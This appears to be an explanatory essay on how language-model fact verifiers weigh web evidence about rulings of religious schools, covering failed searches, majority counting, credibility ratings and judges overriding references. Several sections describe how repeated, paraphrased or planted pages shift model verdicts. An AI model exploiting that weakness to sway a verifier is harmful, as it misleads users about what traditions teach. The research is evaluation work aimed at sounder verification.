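Rulings in poorly indexed manuals call for a different response. Let q be the probability that a claim is true after the failed search, L the harm from passing on a false claim, and M the harm from rejecting a true one. Rejecting the claim is better when (1 − q)L is greater than qM. With q at 0.17, this holds if L is more than about a fifth of M. With q at 0.74, L has to be nearly three times M. L may well be that large when a family is about to divide an inheritance, and a verifier could then reasonably refuse to vouch for the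 ruling. But it should say "not confirmed, ask a scholar of this school", because the ruling is still more likely true than false.

A uniform penalty for claims that are not found also affects schools unequally. If a verifier rejects every claim it cannot find, it rejects 5% of correct claims about a school with coverage of 0.95 and 70% of correct claims about a school with coverage of 0.30. The second school's rulings would look far less reliable, even if the chatbot reported both schools equally well.

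Chatbots can reduce the problem by citing a book and chapter for each ruling, so that the verifier can check one passage instead of the whole web. If the book is available and the passage doesn't contain the ruling, the citation is very probably wrong. But the school may still hold the ruling, and may state it in another manual.

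## How verifiers weigh a majority of sources against a minority

Suppose the search does find the minority position. A verifier is checking "In the Shafi'i school, the noon and afternoon prayers may be combined because of rain", and one of its ten results is a Shafi'i page that confirms this. The other nine come from Hanafi, Maliki and Hanbali sites, and all say that these prayers may not be combined for rain. The right verdict is still "supported", because the claim is only about the Shafi'i school, but the judge has to reach it from nine denials and one confirmation.

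### What a count of pages can show

The nine pages describe other schools, so each has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim about Shafi'is. Counting sources is more useful when they all describe the Shafi'i school. If nine Shafi'i manuals permitted the combination and one forbade it, the one that forbade it would probably record a dissenting or superseded view.

Counting pages can support the claim "Most scholars forbid it" if the pages represent scholars evenly. Suppose 60 of 100 scholars permit a practice and have one English page each, while the 40 who forbid it have four each. The search then draws on 60 pages in favour and 160 against, so the 40% of scholars who forbid the practice account for 73% of the pages.

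For the unqualified claim that worshippers may combine the two prayers, the number of pages matters only if agreement among the people who wrote them is evidence that the claim is true. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the conditions under which such agreement is evidence in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and a copied fatwa

An odd number n of jurors answer a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Each juror is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The probability P that the majority is right is then

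P = the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from n. If p is 0.6, P is 0.73 for nine jurors and about 0.98 for 101. If p is 0.4, P is only 0.27 for nine jurors, and adding more makes the majority less reliable still.

Each assumption is hard to defend in religious law. A relativist denies that the bare claim has a single correct answer. A realist thinks it has one, but has no independent record of correct rulings to show that jurists are right more than half the time. Jurists of one school are also far from independent, because they study the same manuals and generally follow earlier rulings.

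Copied pages break the independence assumption. Suppose ten websites carry the same fatwa, in which one mufti forbids the combination, and two other jurists who studied the question separately permit it. Assume that each of the three is right with probability p = 0.6 and that both answers are equally likely at the start. Each independent opinion then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A verifier that counts pages has ten against two, so it calculates odds of 1.5^8, or about 26 to 1, that the mufti is right, a probability of 0.96. Counting people gives one against two and a probability of 0.40. The nine extra websites add no evidence, because they would carry the same text whether the mufti was right or wrong.

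Jurists who share a teacher are only partly independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. If the errors have correlation ρ, k estimates count as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, ten estimates count as 1.8 and a thousand count as 2.0. Rulings aren't numerical estimates, so the formula is only a rough guide to how soon extra jurists from one school stop adding evidence.

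Counting every school or website once can also be a mistake. Shao and colleagues showed models six reports, three from each of two sources, with each report right 65% of the time. When the three reports from a source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without help, and an instruction to count each source once made them worse. The same instruction hurt Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were independent and helped it when they were copies. A verifier would likewise lose evidence if it counted several Shafi'i jurists as one source when each had reexamined the question.

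### GroupQA

Experiments on contested questions began with pairs of documents. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, used a dataset called ConflictingQA to give models one web paragraph arguing for "yes" and one arguing for "no", so there was no majority to follow. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, extended this to groups of documents with GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 yes-or-no questions and 15,058 documents, about nine per question.

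GPT-4o wrote the questions on 95 topics, including ethics and world religions as well as cardiology and cloud computing. One example is "Is nuclear power considered renewable?" Naphade searched Google for both the yes and the no answer, took the most relevant paragraph from each page, and left out web addresses and dates. Two language models had to agree on which side each document took.

This design makes the evidence more balanced than an ordinary search would, with an average of 4.5 documents for "yes" and 4.7 for "no". Naphade also dropped 313 questions for which the search found nothing on one side. GroupQA therefore applies to minority positions that a search can find. The paper doesn't report results for religion or ethics separately.

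The first two columns of results in the table come from showing a model all the documents on a question. For the other two, Naphade took 200 questions and added as many as ten documents that all opposed the model's initial answer. These were either distinct documents or paraphrases of a single one.

| Model | Agreed with the majority | Changed its answer | Changed by distinct documents | Changed by paraphrases |
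|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 73% | 17.1% | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 10.4% | 67.3% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69% | 12.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 68% | 21.5% | 63.7% | 75.6% |

The agreement figures look like deference to the majority, but the documents caused little of it. Llama changed its answer on only 12.1% of questions, so at least 57% of its answers must have matched the majority before it read anything. By the same reasoning, the documents can have raised agreement by at most 10 to 22 points, depending on the model. Models learn from much the same web that the search covers, which probably explains most of the rest. (How far the documents moved Llama's probabilities is unclear. The text gives an average shift of 0.074 towards "yes", while the table implies 0.007.)

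A model's initial view can also affect how much weight it gives a document. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found that, on reasoning and science problems, models accept a proposed answer more readily if they already considered it likely. If the same is true for religious law, pages from a large school would have an advantage beyond their number.

Paraphrases of one document changed more answers than distinct documents did, by 6 to 12 points. This gap is modest for 200 questions, though it appeared in all four models. Part of it may have arisen because GroupQA has fewer than five documents per side on average, so the series of distinct documents may often have been shorter than the series of paraphrases.

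When a model did change its answer, however, it needed fewer distinct documents (an average of 1.3 to 1.5) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2). For Llama, distinct documents were more effective when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more effective as the number grew. The averages also cover only the questions on which the answer changed. Paraphrases eventually changed more answers, and the additional ones were probably the hardest to change, which would raise the paraphrase average. The results therefore suggest that repetition can be more effective than diversity when there are many documents, but that a second distinct document is more effective than a second paraphrase.

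Repetition mattered less, and models needed more evidence to change their answers, when they first saw one document on each side. In this setup, distinct documents had more effect than paraphrases for Llama, but paraphrases were still sometimes stronger in smaller models. A verifier could therefore search specifically for the named school, so that the results include at least one of its pages.

### Repetition, number, order and rank

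GroupQA's paraphrases add text and also appear to add sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested these effects separately in 13 open-weight models. It set invented social-media accounts against an invented government agency, whose information the models otherwise tended to favour. When two accounts gave the same information in separate tables, answers moved towards the accounts by an average of 33.9 points. Naming both accounts above a single table moved answers by only 6.2 points. Showing one account's table twice moved answers by 30.0 points, although this added no source.

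The way a text is divided can change how much weight a model gives it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models the same 160 words as either one record or four. Splitting text from one source into four records raised its influence by 10 to 33 points. A verifier that cuts a long fatwa into several passages could therefore give it extra weight, even without retrieving any copies.

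News articles are often copied, and some model judges treat the copies as confirmation. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English articles had a near-copy at another outlet. They then tested judges on false claims about invented people. phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when given one report and 90% when given three identical reprints. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

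A note saying that the reprints all came from one wire story barely affected phi4. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, although it had accepted some from a single report. It also rejected true claims about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than a correction to the number of sources. Labelling copied fatwas as copies could therefore make a verifier reject a ruling that it would have accepted from one page.

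Removing copies before they reach the judge avoids that problem, but software must first find them. A standard text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 200 articles that the language model phi4 had reworded. A second test, which compares the names and numbers in two articles, caught 91% of the reworded articles but only 17% of ordinary articles that journalists had based on a shared source. Both tests would probably miss one fatwa site's paraphrase of another site's ruling.

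Some models give copied reports less weight when they are told where each report came from. In *What Counts as Evidence?* by Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 points, and adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation moved them by 5.7. Replacing the shared observation with a separate one moved them by 58.7 points. The same replacement moved GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. The scenarios were invented and gave the origin of every report, which web pages seldom do.

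The effect of document order varies widely between models. Naphade found that Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the document supporting it came first. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, changing the order of the reports shifted choices by 44 points in Qwen3.5-27B and by 39 points in the opposite direction in InternVL3.5-14B, but by only 0.2 points in GPT-6 Sol and 2.3 in Claude Opus 4.7. Designers can check for order effects by running the judge again with the pages in a different order.

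None of these experiments varies a page's rank in the search results. Rank determines whether the judge sees a page and often where the page appears in the prompt, so some of its effect is an order effect. Relevance to the query, which search engines also reward, has a separate effect. Wan and colleagues averaged over both orders and found that a paragraph won more often when it had an added opening line saying that the text was about the question. Adding scientific references or a neutral tone did little or hurt. The models date from 2023, but if newer judges behave similarly, a fatwa site that uses the reader's question as its title has an advantage over a manual that never states the question.

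### Answers that hide disagreement

A chatbot writing a longer answer can also leave the disagreement out. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure this by checking each atomic claim against each document separately. A language model labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. With D⁺ for the number of supporting documents and D⁻ for the number of contradicting ones, the two scores are

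CS-C = claims with at least one document on each side / all claims

CS-R = the average over all claims of D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

Lower scores are better. A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it, so a sentence such as "the schools differ on this" can score well.

If nine pages oppose the combination and one supports it, "worshippers may not combine the two prayers" has a ratio of 0.1 and "worshippers may combine them" has 0.9. CS-C treats the two sentences alike because both omit the disagreement. CS-R penalises the minority ruling nine times as heavily, and it counts every reprint in full because all documents have equal weight. "Shafi'is permit the combination" should score 0 on both measures, but only if the labelling model labels the other nine pages as irrelevant to it.

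The labelling is fairly accurate. On 2,293 test items from existing datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 90% of the conflicts and correctly labelled 98% of the items without one. On the items from ConflictingQA, which are closest to disputes between schools, it correctly labelled only 84% of those without a conflict.

Liu and colleagues then gave three models conflicting documents on 100 ConflictingQA topics and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. Between 51% and 54% of the claims in the reports were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Asking the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered this share by only one to two points. More detailed instructions did no better overall, and Qwen3-32B's share rose from 54% to 56%.

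These figures may overstate how much disagreement the reports left out. The detailed instructions told the models to attribute information, and Liu and colleagues suspect that sentences like "A reports X" and "B reports Y" each still counted as one-sided. A report that gives each school's ruling could therefore score badly, so the measure needs to treat attributed claims separately before anyone uses it on religious law.

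Models may detect a conflict without reporting it. In *Knowing Before Answering* by Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), a simple classifier used the internal activations of 16 models to distinguish sufficient, insufficient and conflicting evidence with up to 91% accuracy. Most of the models did little better than chance when prompted to make the same distinction. The models Naphade tested did better, detecting conflicts about 90% of the time when asked. But they were less accurate at identifying which side each document supported when nearly all the documents were on one side, as in the rain example.

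Asking the judge to explain its verdict may not help much either. When Naphade asked Llama which document had influenced its answer most, it named the right one on only 26% of questions.

### When following the majority is reasonable

On ordinary facts, a verifier is usually right to follow the majority of sources. If nine pages give Marie Curie's birthplace as Warsaw and one gives Paris, the one is probably wrong. Historians can check birth records, so sources on such facts are right much more often than they are wrong. Mistakes also tend to differ, because a careless writer could name any of dozens of cities, and nine writers working independently are unlikely to pick the same wrong one. If a verifier gave no weight to the number of sources, a single planted page could lead it to reject a well-documented fact.

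The argument is weaker for rules with exceptions, even secular ones. Liu and colleagues tested whether models answer more truthfully after learning which of their claims have conflicting evidence. Answers mostly improved, but one model became less accurate about chewing gum in Singapore. It first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal, then changed its answer because several documents said that chewing it was illegal too. A verifier could similarly reject an accurate statement of a religious ruling because more web pages state the ruling without its conditions.

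The argument mostly fails for bare rulings on which schools disagree, because they have no equivalent of the birth record and jurists can agree because they inherited the same answer. A verdict such as "conflicting evidence" would describe the pages better than one decided by majority vote.

Some religious traditions decide by majority, but that doesn't support judging a claim by counting sources. Rabbinic courts follow the majority of their judges, and in the Talmud, Rabbi Eliezer's colleagues outvote him although a voice from heaven takes his side. This rule counts only qualified judges, and it settles what people should do, so it is still true that Rabbi Eliezer disagreed. Most classical theorists of Islamic law required all the qualified jurists of a generation to agree before they called a ruling a binding consensus, so a nine-to-one split would not meet their standard.

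When a claim attributes a position to a named school, pages about anyone else's position are irrelevant, even if they are the majority. A verifier should therefore set aside every page that doesn't report the named school's position before it weighs the evidence. In the rain example, that leaves one page, which confirms the claim.

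## Which sources count as credible on religion and ethics

A verifier should rely on that one Shafi'i page only if the page is credible about what Shafi'is hold. Credibility ratings usually give a whole website one score, but a site can be an excellent source for one claim and useless for another. Credibility is therefore better defined relative to a claim. A source is credible on a claim to the extent that it is more likely to state the claim if the claim is true than if it is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio, as with failed searches.

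Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian denomination, teach that Christians must refuse blood transfusions. The table applies the definition to their official website, jw.org, using invented numbers and a starting probability of 0.5 for each claim.

| Claim | Chance that the site states it if true | If false | Ratio | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses teach that Christians must refuse transfusions. | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 0.99 |
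| Witnesses have always taught this. | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Christians must refuse transfusions. | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 |

A denomination's publications are good evidence of what it teaches, because it has little reason to publish a teaching it doesn't hold. They are less reliable about its history, which it may want to look consistent. If its leaders believe that transfusions are wrong, it would publish that whether or not it's true. A member who accepts the leaders' authority would count the publication as evidence that transfusions are wrong, but a neutral verifier can't. Similarly, in secular ethics, Kant's essay on lying to a murderer is the best evidence of his view, but his authorship doesn't make its arguments any stronger.

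### Opponents, rivals and revised histories

Sometimes a school's own texts are missing. The Mu'tazilites, an early school of Islamic theology, held that human reason can recognise right and wrong without revelation. For centuries most readers knew them mainly through their opponents' writings, until an Egyptian expedition to Yemen in the early 1950s found much of a long work by the Mu'tazilite judge Abd al-Jabbar.

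An opponent of a religious school who quotes one of its books and gives the chapter is a fairly good source, because readers can check the quotation. A paraphrase is weaker, and the opponent's own conclusion may not be the school's view. For example, critics wrote that the Mu'tazilites denied God's attributes, whereas the Mu'tazilites held that God has knowledge and power but that these are not separate from God. If a verifier finds only accounts by such critics, it can confirm that opponents attributed the view to the school, but not that the school held it.

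Two bodies may also claim to speak for the same tradition. The followers of Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, founder of the Ahmadiyya movement in British India, split in 1914. The larger group regards him as a prophet, and the smaller Lahore group regards him as a reformer. Each group's website is a strong source on its own teaching but a weak one on the other's. The claim "Ahmadis hold that he was a prophet" is therefore incomplete, and the verifier should check it separately for each group, because relying on the larger group's website for both would leave out the Lahore position.

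A group can also misreport its own past. Charles Taze Russell, whose Bible Student movement became the Jehovah's Witnesses, launched *Zion's Watch Tower and Herald of Christ's Presence* in 1879. The title reflects his belief that Christ had returned invisibly in 1874. Witnesses now date this event to 1914, and a 1993 issue of *The Watchtower* presented the magazine as having consistently taught the later date. But a history the organisation published that year describes the earlier belief. That admission is more credible than the claim of consistency, because an organisation is unlikely to invent an embarrassing change of doctrine.

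Outsiders make mistakes about this too. Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website that rates publishers, states in its review *Jehovah's Witnesses (jw.org)* that Russell predicted Christ's return for 1914. A verifier should look for documents from the period the claim is about, so the 1879 journal is better evidence of Russell's teaching than the modern magazine or the review.

Scholarship can help with the rest of the history, but not all of it is clearly official or clearly independent. Barker (2025), an outside scholar who founded a research network on religious movements, wrote *Jehovah's Witnesses Worldview Traditions* for schools. Chu and Peltonen, both practising Witnesses, present their book *Jehovah's Witnesses* as "neither apologia nor official account". A filter that accepted only outsiders would exclude their book, although they know the community's daily life at first hand.

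### How rating sites treat religious publishers

Media Bias/Fact Check has reviewed 10,808 sources, according to its *About This Data* page. Since January 2025, it has combined human scores for political, social and journalistic aspects of a site, according to its *Methodology*. The table includes its reviews of Vatican Radio/News, WikiIslam, IslamiCity and Aish.com.

| Site | Who runs it | Credibility | Main reasons given |
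|---|---|---|---|
| jw.org | Jehovah's Witnesses | Low | Failed predictions, rejection of science |
| Answers in Genesis | A creationist ministry | Low | Rejection of evolution |
| Aish.com | An Orthodox Jewish outreach network | Medium | Religious views that conflict with science |
| IslamiCity | A Muslim non-profit | Medium | Some poor sources, religious pseudoscience |
| WikiIslam | Ex-Muslims of North America | Medium | One-sided, mostly negative coverage |
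| Vatican News | The Holy See | High | Proper sourcing, clean fact-check record |
| KSL.com | A company owned by the Latter-day Saints' church | High | Proper sourcing, little editorialising |

These seven sites are not a random sample, but they show that religious ownership alone doesn't lead to a low rating. Media Bias/Fact Check rates KSL.com, a local news site, much as it would any other broadcaster. Conflict with science matters much more. Media Bias/Fact Check's review *Answers in Genesis* explains the ministry's low rating with the words "we rate sources based on scientific consensus". The reviewer also discloses once arguing with the ministry's head on Facebook and being blocked.

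Scientific consensus is the right standard for claims about the age of the Earth. But for the claim that Answers in Genesis teaches a young Earth, its own website is the best available source. None of the reasons in the table concerns whether a site describes its own religion accurately. WikiIslam, a critics' site, has the same credibility rating as IslamiCity, which belongs to a Muslim organisation, so the rating can't help a verifier choose between them on what Muslims believe.

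Other rating companies also score whole publications. Ad Fontes Media's *National Catholic Register Bias and Reliability* rates the newspaper "Unreliable, Problematic". NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* describes nine weighted criteria on credibility and transparency, worth 100 points in total. A site therefore has the same score whether a verifier is checking a claim about vaccines or about fasting.

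### From a rating to a filter

A filter can use ratings to exclude sites. Hearing Voices' *Iffy Index of Unreliable Sources* lists sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as low in credibility and classes as conspiracy-pseudoscience or questionable. jw.org meets these criteria. The index associates a low rating with regularly failing fact checks, but Media Bias/Fact Check's review of jw.org lists no failed fact checks.

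A verifier that blocked jw.org would lose the best evidence of what Jehovah's Witnesses teach. It might mark a correct claim about their teachings as unsupported, or rely on former members and critics. Combining several credibility ratings doesn't necessarily prevent these errors. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* converts blacklists, categories and numerical scores to one scale, which covers more websites but drops the reasons behind each rating. A verifier given only the final number can't distinguish a site that lost points for inventing quotations from one that lost points for rejecting evolution.

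Ratings also have gaps. For *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to Google, Bing and six AI search engines, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Media Bias/Fact Check had rated 16% to 29% of the domains the AI engines cited, 18% of Google's and 9% of Bing's. The researchers left out unrated domains. About half of the ratings gave a category but no number, so the researchers used the category's average.

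Media Bias/Fact Check's numbers for factual reporting rise as reliability falls. Zhang and colleagues therefore converted them to a scale from −10 (least factual) to 10 (most factual):

new score = 10 − 20 × (old score + 1) / 11

Wikipedia, which made up about a third of the scored citations, scored −0.9. Applying the formula to the religious sites gives 5.5 for Vatican News, −4.7 for jw.org, and −0.9 for both WikiIslam and Aish.com, the same as Wikipedia. The averages for whole search engines are also hard to interpret. Bing scored best mainly because it often linked to cambridge.org and to its own domain, bing.com.

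Leaving out unrated domains did no harm in this study, because it aimed to describe citations. A verifier that did the same would discard between 71% and 91% of the domains, probably including nearly every site about a small school of religious law, since the ratings mostly cover news and politics. If it removed only sites with low ratings, it would exclude jw.org but keep an unrated, anonymous blog about the Witnesses.

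Search ranking also filters sources, even when nobody has rated them. When an AI engine cited a domain that Bing or Google also returned for the same query, the domain's most common rank was first (23% of cases for Bing and 15% for Google). But 37% of domains appeared only in AI search, and most of the AI engines cited less popular sites than Google did, which could help small religious publishers. The pages unique to AI search were also somewhat easier to read, so a fatwa site in plain English may have an advantage over a translated legal manual. Zhang and colleagues didn't analyse religious queries separately, so both effects on religious sources are guesses.

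The last filter is the judge's prompt. An instruction to prefer "independent, authoritative sources" could steer the judge away from Shafi'i manuals when it checks a claim about Shafi'i law. It would be better to tell the judge to use a group's current texts for what it teaches now, and dated documents and historians for what it taught earlier. Wikipedia's policy on a community's own website already makes part of this distinction.

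### Governments, newspapers and individuals

Judges may prefer some sources even when they aren't instructed to. To measure this, Schuster and colleagues gave each of their 13 models two tables about the same invented person, place or product. The tables differed in one detail, such as nationality. They recorded how likely the model was to choose each answer, then added invented sources to the tables and measured the change. If the probability of an answer rose from 0.50 to 0.65, the sources had shifted it by 15 percentage points.

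Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social-media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while academic titles, age and gender had little effect. Repeating tables, as described earlier, could reverse the preference for a government agency.

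In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's answer about which source it trusted was the opposite of the preference it had shown when choosing between tables. Designers therefore can't rely on asking a judge how it weighs religious sources.

Telling models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Additional training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and added a prompt about credibility. In conflicts between a government agency and a social-media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

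The experiment included no religious sources or disputed doctrines, and all the models are now fairly old. But a preference for government sources would cause problems on some religious questions. Pakistan's constitution classes Ahmadis as non-Muslims, while Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims. The government is the best source on what its law says, but Ahmadis are the best source on how they see themselves. Schuster and colleagues say that no single ranking suits every context, and warn that institutional views can drown out marginalised people who are more credible on a particular matter.

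### Spiritual leaders, scientists and a river forecaster

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) compared spiritual and scientific testimony directly, using six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

In one study, Guan attributed two meaningless statements in New-Age language to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. Six models rated them, once as themselves and once in the role of 301 real survey participants, for a total of twelve conditions. The participants had given the scientist an average of 4.34 out of 7 and the spiritual leader 3.69. The models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten conditions and the two about equally in the other two. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the scientist was rated higher in ten of the twelve conditions, mainly because the spiritual leader's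 ratings fell. With only two statements in each style, the study can't show how widely this pattern holds.

Another study measured how much people's confidence in a belief would change if a trusted expert called its mechanism "a mystery". Their ratings fell by 0.61 points out of 7 for religious beliefs and 1.13 for scientific ones. When models played the role of the same people, their ratings fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points for scientific beliefs but hardly changed for religious ones. When the models answered as themselves, their initial ratings were 2.1 to 3.4 for religious beliefs and 5.5 to 6.1 for scientific ones.

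The last study was set in an invented village where two men forecast the river's level. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, explanations of other events, such as goat pens or burial-ground spirits as the cause of a summer fever. Before anyone endorsed them, the spiritual explanations scored between 0 and 7. Guan also had the models answer as lifelong residents of a village where everyone accepts that spirits exist, which raised these starting scores to between 26 and 63. The table shows how many points higher an explanation scored when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did.

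| Model | Natural cause | Spiritual cause | Natural cause, as resident | Spiritual cause, as resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

The low starting scores could explain the small effect on spiritual claims in the original version, since a model that scores a claim as almost certainly false is unlikely to change that score much. This seems to fully explain Qwen's result, because the effect appeared once its starting score rose. For Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, and less clearly for DeepSeek, a large gap remained. Those models apparently treated skill at forecasting a river as irrelevant to knowledge of spirits, which is reasonable. The record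 barely affected Llama's scores for anything except new forecasts.

A general distrust of religious sources doesn't explain these results. The models preferred a spiritual leader to a scientist on spiritual language. They also gave the village's spirits low scores before any source had endorsed them, so those scores reflect doubt about the claims. In the resident version, Sonnet gave the better forecaster a 20.8-point advantage on spiritual causes when he credited his forecasts to the river spirit, compared with 2.0 points when he credited a measuring post.

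One result does look like distrust. In the original version, the extra weight that every model gave the better forecaster on natural causes fell by about 5 to 18 points when he credited a spirit instead of the measuring post. A religious publisher that attributes its knowledge to revelation might similarly lose credibility on ordinary facts, such as the date of a council. But Haiku and Qwen gave the forecaster no more weight when he credited intuition than when he credited a spirit, so for them the problem may be the lack of a method that anyone can check.

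A judge could therefore doubt that prayer works and still trust an imam about how Shafi'is pray. Guan didn't test this, because none of the questions is about what a tradition teaches. Using invented spirits may also exaggerate the models' doubts, since real-world religious claims, such as "God answers prayer", had starting scores of 27 to 45 points in the five models with complete results.

### Testing real religious institutions

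An experiment on real institutions would need to show a judge the same passage attributed to different sources, such as a school's own council, a rival body, a university historian and a critics' site, and also with no source. The judge would then assess what the school teaches now, what it taught in the past and whether the teaching is right. If the judge treats credibility as relative to the claim, the council's name should matter most for the school's present teaching, less for its history and not at all for whether the teaching is right.

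Because of the preference for government sources, the experiment should compare institutions with the same government status. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta and the office of Oman's Grand Mufti are both state bodies that issue Islamic rulings, but the Omani office follows the Ibadi school. If a judge rated the Egyptian office as more credible on its own school's law than the Omani office on Ibadi law, government status couldn't explain the difference. Familiarity still could explain it, so the experiment should also include invented councils, little-known rulings and a rating of each claim without a source. It would need many more items than Guan's eight pairs of explanations. Each source should appear only once, in varying order, so that repetition and position don't affect the result.

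Guan proposes a follow-up in which one forecaster builds a track record on natural predictions and another on spiritual ones. For religious law, the record could measure how accurately a source reports what a school teaches. Suppose one website's descriptions of a school matched the school's manuals in 18 of 20 cases, and another's matched in 10. Researchers can check this record without deciding whether the school is right, and it is directly relevant to judging the website's next claim about what the school teaches. If a judge gave the more accurate website extra weight when a university ran it, but not when a mosque did, that would be much better evidence of distrust than anything in the village experiment.

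## When the judge's own beliefs override the evidence

A judge can receive the right page from a credible source and still return the wrong verdict. Suppose a verifier shows its judge a passage from a Shafi'i manual that permits combining the noon and afternoon prayers in rain, and asks whether the passage supports the claim "Shafi'is permit combining the noon and afternoon prayers in rain". The correct verdict is "supported". If the judge answers "refuted" because most of what it learned in training forbids the combination, its parametric knowledge has overridden the evidence.

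A model's "belief" here means an answer it gives consistently when it has no evidence. To show that a belief overrode the evidence, researchers have to record the belief first, and then show that the model makes more errors when the evidence contradicts it. A single wrong verdict isn't enough, because the model may have misread the passage.

Whether a school of thought holds a ruling doesn't depend on the judge's view of that ruling, so that view is no reason to override evidence that the school holds it. A judge is sometimes right to override evidence, for instance when a planted page misstates a well-documented fact.

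### Swapping the answer key

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges on a task that resembles marking an exam with an answer key. The judge sees a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate agrees with the reference. The 3,452 questions came from four sets: NaturalQuestions-Open, PopQA, SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). The experiment had four steps:

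1. The researchers replaced each reference with a wrong one. In a random swap, they took another answer of the same type from the same set, so a person replaced a person. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer.
2. They kept only swaps that contradicted the judges' own answers.
3. GPT-4o wrote one candidate answer to match the original reference and one to match the swapped reference.
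4. Each judge graded both candidates against both references.

In one question, the answer completes the statement that Iceland is made up of a series of something. The original reference is "volcanoes", and the swapped reference is "glaciers", a plausible alternative. When given the swapped reference, the judge should accept "glaciers" and reject "volcanoes", whatever it has learned about Iceland.

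The table shows results, in percent, for random swaps on SciQ. The last two columns are for the swapped reference, where a perfect judge would score 100 and 0, respectively.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted the matching answer | Accepted the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 |
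| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 8.2 |

GPT-4o scored 49.8%, about what guessing would produce, because it rejected most answers of both kinds. Llama accepted the true answer almost twice as often as the one that matched the reference. Qwen-3-4B-think, a small reasoning model, mostly accepted both. In a verifier, a judge like GPT-4o would reject correct claims about a school, while one like Qwen-3-4B-think would let false claims through.

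Random swaps can produce nonsense, such as naming the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. Plausible swaps are a better comparison for disputes between schools, where every ruling is at least a sensible answer. They lowered accuracy less than random swaps did. On SciQ, the drop was 22.0 points for GPT-4o, 13.2 for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.3 for GPT-5. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every question set with either kind of swap.

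### Is belief the cause?

Judges might do badly with swapped references for some other reason, such as trouble following unusual instructions. To test this, Lee and colleagues took the questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and used that answer as the swapped reference. On NaturalQuestions-Open, the difference in accuracy between original and swapped references nearly disappeared, so the judges could follow swapped references that matched their own answers.

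This control is less clear-cut than it looks. The original reference is now the one that contradicts the judge's belief, so a judge that always favoured its own belief should have done badly with that reference instead, but this didn't happen. Perhaps models have little confidence in their mistaken answers and can recognise the right one when it is given. Some of the disagreements are also slight. In one example, the reference is "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer is "secularism".

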